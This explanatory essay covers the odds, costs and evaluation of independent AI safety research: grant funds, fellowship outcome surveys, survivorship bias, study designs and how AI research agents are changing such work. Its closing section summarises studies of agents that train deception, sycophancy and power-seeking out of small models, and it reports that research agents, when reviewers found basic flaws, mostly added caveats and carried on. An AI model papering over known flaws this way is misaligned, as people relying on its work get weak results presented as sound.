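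Bergal had ended the requirement that all grants be public, and had stopped requiring the managers to write detailed reports. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she defended this choice, while acknowledging that it gave up some public knowledge in exchange for more good grants. She also named seven grants or grantees she considered "great", among them Robert Miles, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the podcast AXRP and MATS itself. The list shows what some of the best grants achieved, but it is little help in estimating how often grants succeeded, because she chose seven from several hundred, and several of the seven were projects or organisations.

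One forum user asked the LTFF what fraction of people who had received upskilling grants were doing useful work in the same area several years later, and said the answer would affect how strongly they recommended the route. A fund manager replied that nothing was public yet, but that light internal checks suggested these grants often helped people into useful work fairly quickly. The fund was also planning retrospective evaluations with outside groups. No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund announced its closure. Parikh mentioned the fund's track record in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* but gave no figures on what its grantees went on to do.

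Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it when making recommendations to donors, which is some evidence that outsiders thought the fund made sensible decisions. But this doesn't imply that most grantees succeeded, because a fund can be worth supporting if only a few of its grants do very well.

Other funders have supported enough people for a useful study of outcomes. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists $7,486,651 that Open Philanthropy recommended between 2022 and 2025 for people pursuing careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks. At the LTFF's average of $43,000 a grant, that would fund about 174 people. The programme covered more than AI, and no public count of its outcomes seems to exist.

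Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran large surveys in 2020 and 2023, but they didn't measure how often people who try this route succeed. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by one of its grantmakers, the later survey asked 329 people who already worked on reducing catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter put a university group among their top four influences, and 12 people, or 4%, named LessWrong.

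A survey of people who entered the field can show how many of them used LessWrong, but not how many LessWrong users tried to enter and failed. The 12 people might have come from 50 who tried or from 5,000. The post's author also warned that Coefficient Giving found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations it funded, and that respondents may have been more likely to mention those organisations because Coefficient Giving was asking.

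The same post quotes Hobbhahn on the personal grants that supported his early research, including one from the LTFF in 2022. He says they were very important to him because he could worry less about whether the work was financially responsible, and because it encouraged him that someone else had bet money on him. The grantmaker admits choosing the post's examples partly for their flavour, and all the people in them now do work the grantmaker considers valuable. Hobbhahn's account shows how a grant can help, but someone whose grant did not lead to valuable work could have felt the same encouragement.

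### Alumni of mentored programmes

The fellowships have published more about their outcomes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview from May 2026, cites MATS's figure that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but cautions that MATS is prestigious and may be better than most fellowships at placing people in jobs. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that around 80% of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships were still working in AI safety, though Clay called the result preliminary.

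People can stay in the field without advancing. In Clay's data, 11.1% of fellows did another fellowship after the one being counted, even though none of the nine fellowships is designed to be much more senior than the others. Someone on a third fellowship may be learning a lot or may be unable to find a job, and a count of people still in the field includes both.

The 2024 MATS survey is more useful here because it separates independent researchers from people with jobs. Its main weakness is that only 46% of alumni replied. If a share *x* of respondents had some outcome, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 0.46*x* (if no non-respondents had it) to 0.46*x* + 0.54 (if all of them did).

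| Outcome | Respondents | Lowest possible share of alumni | Highest possible share of alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning in alignment or control | 49% | 23% | 77% |
| The same, or researching independently | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

The extremes are unlikely, but people who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the respondents' figures are more likely too high than too low.

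A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS considers them heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact. The share of respondents working at AI safety organisations is also unclear, because a table by cohort gives 83% to 100% while the accompanying summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The analysis has no separate figure for people working independently.

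Publication rates depend heavily on when fellows are surveyed. All six respondents from cohort 5.0 had published something since MATS, compared with 33% of the 18 from cohort 8.1, who had finished much more recently. A paper can take most of a year to write and get accepted, so the later fellows weren't necessarily worse researchers. For the same reason, a funder that checks on grantees after six months will miss much of what they eventually publish.

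The success rate also depends heavily on whom a programme admits and what its evaluators count. AI Safety Camp, which is open to people at an earlier stage, looks much less successful than MATS. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, used a survey and tracked participants' careers to estimate that 5–10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers. It tried to count the new researchers the camp had produced, which is a stricter test than counting participants who later worked somewhere in the field. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, which disclosed that Arb's directors were camp alumni with friends in the community, but evaluators trying to flatter a client would probably have reported a higher figure.

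At the other end of the range, Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows in its safety fellowship later joined the company full-time, and that others went to work on safety elsewhere. These fellows had close mentorship from Anthropic's researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. Their mentors could observe them for months before the company decided whom to hire.

People who work alone usually haven't been through a program's selection process or had its help. The camp's 5–10% may therefore be a better starting point for estimating their odds than the 80% for MATS, though the camp also provides a team and a research project. The few people who turn down a selective fellowship to work alone should expect better odds.

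### Why published accounts mislead

People considering the route often read accounts by others who have tried it. These accounts show what can go wrong, but counting them badly overstates the success rate, because people who succeed are more likely to write about it. A new job gives them a reason to look back. People who drift away over several months have no obvious moment to write a post, and those who plan to apply for more funding may not want to advertise a failure. Richard Möhn, who described leaving the field after four years, is an exception.

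Suppose that 100 people try this route and organisations hire 10 of them. If eight of those 10 publish an account of their experience, and nine of the other 90 do, a newcomer who reads all 17 accounts will see a success rate of 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

In general, if *p* is the true success rate, *s* the share of successful people who publish and *f* the share of unsuccessful people who publish, the proportion of accounts that describe a success is

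*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, this is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09). If 40% of the unsuccessful people published instead of 10%, it would fall to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or 18%, still almost double the true rate. Nobody knows the real values of *s* and *f*, so readers can't correct for the bias by adjusting the number of success stories.

This survivorship bias is weaker in Sempere's review because he started from a complete list of grants and looked for each one. He could still miss failures, but he knew how many grants he lacked information about. However, the LTFF's list leaves out the applicants it rejected, who were the majority, and the fund presumably chose people who looked more likely to succeed. For example, 40% of a fund's grantees might later find a job in the field. If the fund is good at recognising talent, many of them might have found one without the grant, and the people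 it rejected might do much worse even with funding.

### What would have happened anyway

To know whether a grant helped, a funder has to estimate what the grantee would have done without it (the counterfactual). Suppose a fund gives 100 people $43,000 each, and three years later 40 of them work in alignment. If 25 of those 40 would have got there anyway, the grants produced 15 additional researchers at a cost of about $287,000 each, compared with $107,500 each if all 40 are counted.

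Programmes usually estimate their counterfactual effect by asking participants. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done otherwise and allowed several answers. Among the answers MATS highlighted, the most common was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%). In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend.

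These answers are some evidence, but people are guessing what they would otherwise have done, and they may want to credit a programme they enjoyed. "Possibly" could also mean anything from a faint chance to a likely one. Fellows who would otherwise have worked alone can't know whether that research would have been any good.

Following rejected applicants would give stronger evidence of whether grants help. Comparing all of them with all grantees would be unfair, since the grantees were probably stronger to begin with. It would be more useful to compare people just above and just below the funding threshold. An application that barely succeeds may differ from one that barely fails only in which manager read it or how much money the fund had that month. If the two groups do very differently afterwards, the grant is a likely reason.

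A fund could do this as follows.

1. Score every application before deciding, and keep the scores.
2. Choose the outcomes in advance, such as employment after three years, published work and whether the person is still in the field.
3. Look up both groups in the same way, through public profiles as well as surveys, because rejected applicants have less reason to reply.
4. Ask researchers to judge the quality of any published work without telling them who received a grant.
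5. Record any other funding, since a person the fund rejected may get the money somewhere else.

Byrnes, for example, found funding elsewhere after the LTFF rejected him. A study that counted him as unfunded would understate how useful grants are.

A fund could go further by giving grants at random to some of the applicants it can't choose between. This would remove most of the doubt about whether the funded and unfunded applicants were alike, without requiring the fund to turn down anyone it clearly preferred. Some managers might be uncomfortable using a lottery for decisions that matter so much to the applicants, but close decisions already involve a good deal of luck.

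The harder problem is finding enough people. If 40% of borderline grantees and 25% of borderline rejects would succeed, a study would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023 and left 615 applications unfunded, but only a fraction of these applications came from individuals seeking to study or do research, and fewer still were near the funding threshold. A fund would probably have to combine several years of applications or cooperate with other funders. Lightcone Commons already collects evaluators' rankings of shared applications, which might make cooperation easier if the applicants agreed.

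The fellowships could run a similar study, since they reject many capable people when mentors have no room. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes telling applicants when they met the standard but missed out for lack of capacity, so that they know to apply again. Following these applicants and comparing them with the ones who got in could also show how capable newcomers do when they have to continue alone.

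Even a well-designed study of grants would miss the effect on the candidates whom grantees displace. When an organisation hires a grantee, it doesn't hire the next candidate on its list. If that candidate was nearly as good, the field gains only the difference between them, although a count of grantees with jobs would treat the hire as a complete success. The gain is larger if the other candidate finds a different safety job, or if the grantee starts something that nobody else would have started.

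Ruth, unlike the fund, needs to know whether six months of independent research would serve her better than six months of applications, a fellowship or part-time study alongside her job. A study of borderline grant applicants would help her decide only if it also recorded what the rejected applicants did next, because some would work alone on savings while others returned to a job or joined a programme.

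## Who should work independently, and whether funders should pay for it

Advice about who should work independently rests mostly on argument, because there are no good figures on what happens to people who do. In November 2022, just before he took six months off from his doctorate to do AI safety research full-time, Hobbhahn described an apparent paradox.

1. Good independent research takes several skills at once. Researchers have to set their own agenda, know how to do research, keep themselves working, and find and correct their own mistakes.
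2. Organisations often want to hire people with those skills.
3. People without them will mostly do poor or inefficient research alone, unless they have a mentor or are especially talented.
4. So few people should do independent research. The skilled should take jobs, and everyone else should get training first.

Hobbhahn didn't accept the conclusion. He thought independent research could make sense for people who do it on the side or between jobs, have an agenda no group pursues, don't want full-time work, can't find a position because there are too few, or simply want to stay independent.

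Some of these cases show that the argument also assumes that anyone who can get a job should take it. A parent with fifteen free hours a week can't accept a full-time job, however skilled they are. Byrnes didn't want to move to another city. A researcher with an unusual agenda might get a job easily, but would probably have to drop the agenda to do it. Hobbhahn expects such researchers to start mentoring others sooner or later, because an agenda good enough to win funding is probably worth having more than one person work on. He gives the example of Wentworth, who had already supervised a group of MATS fellows.

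Hobbhahn considers master's and doctoral students the most obvious candidates, at least for projects of less than a year. They have usually learned to do research elsewhere, so the third premise mostly doesn't apply to them. They also risk little, since they still have a degree to finish if the project fails.

The shortage of posts challenges the second premise. Hobbhahn hoped in 2022 that it was temporary, but competition has grown since. One of the people who help run MATS reported, in the discussion below their late-2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure rises to about 7% if only people who completed every stage are counted. Applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while what the post calls "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates lasted three years,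 applications would increase almost sixfold and the number of working researchers would roughly double.

A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of poor ability than it was in 2022. But many rejected applicants would still do poor research alone, for the reasons in the third premise. They may do better to treat the time as upskilling, because a project that finds nothing new can still teach them a lot if somebody tells them what was wrong with it.

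The paradox still raises a useful question for anyone thinking of working alone: why is no organisation paying them to do this research? "Nobody else works on this problem" and "I can only work part-time" are good answers. Someone whose only answer is that they don't yet know how to do research probably needs a teacher more than a grant.

### The argument from an unsettled field

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth gives a reason to want some researchers outside organisations even if jobs were plentiful. He argues that nobody yet has the right concepts for thinking about alignment, so finding them is a central part of the work. Existing organisations and senior researchers have already committed to particular strategies, and if those rest on the wrong concepts, hiring more people to carry them out won't help much. The field needs people who can look at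 the whole problem and choose a different approach, which independent researchers are free to do because they have no employer's agenda to follow.

Working outside an organisation doesn't give anyone a new approach, however. Shimi observes that people who look for an untried direction usually pick the most obvious one, which is a serious problem for this argument. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* tells beginners that all their project ideas are bad and that nobody will read what they write. It advises them to work like startup founders, by testing a minimal version of an idea, asking people they respect about it, and changing course quickly. That is sensible advice for most beginners, but it works against what Wentworth wants, because the people beginners respect mostly work within existing approaches and may prefer ideas that resemble their own.

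Funders face a similar difficulty. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the most important problems tend to be "illegible", so people who work on them can expect less funding, fewer jobs and less mentorship. If so, funders who back only plans that make sense to outsiders will miss some of the best ones. But confused plans are also hard for outsiders to follow, and there are probably many more of them. The post suggests that researchers balance the difficult work with some that outsiders can recognise more easily, which would give funders something to judge.

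Wentworth was writing for a fairly small group. He thought the field had relied too heavily on undergraduates, partly because they would work for very little money, and he wanted more postgraduates and adjunct professors who had broad technical knowledge and had followed the subject for years. He thought people were very promising if they read existing alignment work and found the strategy obviously wrong for reasons that a typical LessWrong user would miss. His argument is much stronger for a biologist with fifteen years of research experience than for a recent graduate who has read the same blogs as others in the field.

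The argument also fits theory better than experiments. In 2021 Wentworth described alignment as "largely a problem which hasn't happened yet", but researchers have since built public tests for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and many other faults in existing models. Once people agree on a test, an outsider can contribute a better method without rethinking the problem, but an organisation with more computing power can try more methods. Wentworth's argument still applies to deciding what to test. Someone has to define a failure before anyone can measure it, and an organisation that already has a set of tests may be slow to look beyond them.

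### What a funder is betting on

Funders who support independent researchers usually expect most of the grants to achieve little. EA Funds takes this approach, known as hits-based giving, with its new Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). It predicts that most of the fund's grants will have modest or no returns, and that an occasional great success will justify the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund makes 100 grants of $43,000 each. Ninety achieve nothing, nine produce research worth $100,000 each, and one produces research worth $10 million. The fund has spent $4.3 million on research worth $10.9 million, a very good result, even though 99 of its grants together cost $4.26 million and returned $0.9 million. A manager who insisted on a high success rate might have rejected the application that led to the $10 million result.

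A fund that works this way is hard to evaluate. If each grant has a 1% chance of being a great success, the 21 or so grants that TAIF's initial funding might cover have only a 19% chance of including one. TAIF's managers could choose well and still have no great success to report for a year or more, but bad managers could have the same record and also blame the odds. The LTFF made more than 820 grants, so at that rate it should have had about eight great successes, and donors could reasonably ask it to identify them.

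Hits-based giving also assumes that a failed grant wastes only money. A venture capitalist can lose only the investment, but a grant-maker can fund work that does harm, for example by helping companies build more powerful AI systems faster. This risk seems small for somebody reproducing a published result and larger for somebody testing a new training method.

Another objection is that grants can support only a small number of independent researchers. A fund that spent $10 million a year on them, slightly more than the LTFF gave away in total in the year to March 2023, could pay only 100 people $100,000 each. Expanding the field to thousands of researchers would mean relying mainly on universities, which can draw on government research budgets, and companies, which can draw on their revenue.

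This is a good reason not to make small grants the field's main way of paying researchers, but it matters less if the grants are temporary. With six months of support each, the same $10 million would pay for 200 people a year, and those who found jobs would no longer need grants. The grants could also go mainly to people whom universities and companies overlook. But all this depends on whether there are jobs for people to move into.

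By 2026, EA Funds was instead preparing for more money than the field could easily use. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending aimed at making the arrival of powerful AI go well. Even $1 billion of that would pay for 10,000 independent researchers at $100,000 each, and nobody could quickly find that many good ones, let alone supervise them. EA Funds concludes that the shortage will be of organisations that can hire people and run projects, so Lundin wants more ways to start them.

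### People or organisations

*AI safety undervalues founders* similarly argues that somebody who starts a research group or training programme multiplies what other people can do, yet the field gives researchers more status and often more pay. The author, a founder, admits a conflict of interest.

A commenter who had helped to select LTFF grantees agreed that more people should found organisations, but thought the arguments for it were weak. If the aim were only to employ more people, large organisations such as Anthropic and DeepMind could already hire plenty of them. The commenter doubted that this would do much good, and expected many young founders to end up selling training material to AI companies. A charity can continue without doing anything useful as long as its donors like it, whereas a business would eventually run out of customers. The commenter therefore thought that founders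 need their own well-developed view of the problem, and should develop it by writing in public or by working for some time with a mentor who does. The author replied that founders should certainly get criticism of their ideas, but needn't publish research or post on forums to do so.

If the commenter is right, independent research is one way to find founders. Hobbhahn, for example, had his agenda before he founded his organisation. In that case, a funder that wants more organisations should still pay some people to develop an idea alone, but it would have less reason to fund someone studying to join an existing team.

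Donors also disagree about whether people or organisations are easier to judge. In the discussion of *Consider giving money to people, not projects*, one participant claimed to get a good idea of how promising somebody was in less than an hour, whereas organisations are more complicated and their results are often hard to measure. Another believed the opposite, at least for donors who spend less than five hours a week on giving, because they can easily find several organisations that are probably effective but make many mistakes when they try to pick exceptional individuals.

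A third participant had given several thousand dollars each to friends who were doing important work and struggling for money. A strong majority later won large grants or contracts from well-respected organisations. That is an impressive record, though nobody knows how many would have succeeded without the gift. It also depended on knowing the friends well, so a fund that gave money this way would be relying on personal acquaintance, as critics complained the LTFF did.

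Someone else in the discussion suggested asking whether one person can do the work and whether anyone could replace that person. An organisation has to register, keep accounts and perhaps rent an office, so if the work needs only one person, it is cheaper to pay them directly. But the project ends if that person loses interest, whereas an organisation can hire a successor. By this test, a mathematician developing a new theory of agents is a good candidate for a personal grant, and a training programme should be an organisation.

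Commenters also disagreed about who does better research. One described a common belief that most people do worse work alone than in an organisation. Another replied that most of the best alignment research seemed to come from independent researchers and teams of three or four. The second commenter accepted that many people working alone get nowhere and that organisations produce more reliable output, but thought a large fraction of that output was harmful because staff drift into making AI systems more powerful. Neither offered data, and they could both be right if results vary more among people working alone. If so, hits-based funders, who accept many failures for a few large successes, should like independent research more than most researchers do.

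### What it costs the person who tries

A fund that makes hundreds of grants can succeed even if most of them fail, but each grantee has only one career. This is probably the best reason for newcomers not to treat a grant as advice. A manager who offers one has decided that the bet is good for the fund, but it may still be a bad bet for the applicant.

The loss of income varies a lot. Daniel, the invented programmer in Chicago, had $39,000 less to spend in his year on grants than he would have had in his old job. Wentworth, who enjoys the work, told postgraduates and adjunct professors in 2021 that they could probably earn more from independent alignment research than in their current positions, so adjuncts who are good at it may give up very little.

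Lost training can matter more than lost pay, especially early in a career. Someone who finishes a mediocre doctorate still has the degree, and a junior programmer at a big company gets experience with large codebases. Someone who spends two years working alone and publishes nothing has little to show the next employer. EA Funds worries that people who can't get money quickly will choose a doctorate or a secure job that might do less good. That worry is reasonable for a fund, but the secure job may be the better choice for many 23-year-olds.

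Hobbhahn worried that independent research would become the "one-size-fits-all solution" whenever organisations lacked room. It could waste talented people's time, and those who had a bad experience might leave the field. Suppose a fund supports 100 beginners, and 15 of them enter the field who otherwise wouldn't have. Another eight would have entered later another way, but give up after a discouraging year. The field has a net gain of seven people, though a fund that looked only at its successes would count at least 15. Nobody has measured how often people give up this way.

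Someone who starts with a short project alongside a job or degree risks much less. If the project goes badly, they lose some evenings but learn something about whether the work suits them. People who have done such a project and have a specific question to pursue can judge much better whether to resign.

### What automated research changes

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, can now do some of the work that an independent researcher might ask a funder to support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, wrote the code and tried again after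 seeing the results.

Each method got a score on three to five public tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*),

where *baseline* is the untrained model's result and 1 is perfect. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve one test scored zero overall.

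For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, plus the computers for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

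The comparison is biased towards the agents. People had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. For that reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also warn that the results may not extend to research without a clear test. But the task resembles many first projects, in which a newcomer adapts a published method to a known problem and checks whether the numbers improve.

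The agents were not especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did. The human ideas were no more original. A language model rated their novelty at 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. When the experimenters made the agents discard familiar ideas, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. The more novel method did much better in a separate behavioural test for power-seeking, but worse for sycophancy. Although the ratings come from a model and cover only two faults, they suggest that Shimi's point about newcomers also applies to experienced researchers, at least when they have only a day to think.

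Agents do much worse when they have to work out what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents, which also ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

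The agents handled the engineering well, surveying the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' initial ideas were also close to the authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers found basic flaws in the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction.

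This looks a lot like Hobbhahn's default path for people working alone. An experienced researcher who can tell when an experiment is too weak could use agents as a team of engineers and attempt projects that used to need a laboratory. A full 48-hour run like Chen's, with five agents, would cost about $960 in model use, and the code is public. A beginner could use the same agents but may accept experiments that an experienced researcher would recognize as too weak.

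Agents could therefore help established independent researchers while making it harder to become one. Replicating a paper or trying a known method on another model is still good practice, but if an agent can produce the result over a weekend, it is less useful to others and weaker evidence of the researcher's ability. Funders who used to get a small finding along with the training may have to decide whether to pay for the training alone. Employers may also need fewer beginners if agents can do this work. *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests that mentors may again look for people who understand the field's larger strategic questions as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

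There is less evidence about what agents can't do than about what they can. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but the team plans to test newer models, which may do better. Someone starting a two-year plan to become good at open-ended research is betting that this kind of judgement will still be scarce when they finish.

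A fund manager reading Ruth's proposal in late 2026 could fairly ask why she needs six months to investigate a discrepancy that AI agents could examine in six days. She might answer that the agents should run most of the experiments, and ask for less money and more compute. She would still have to explain why this discrepancy matters more than others, what result would change her mind, and what she would try if her first explanation was wrong.
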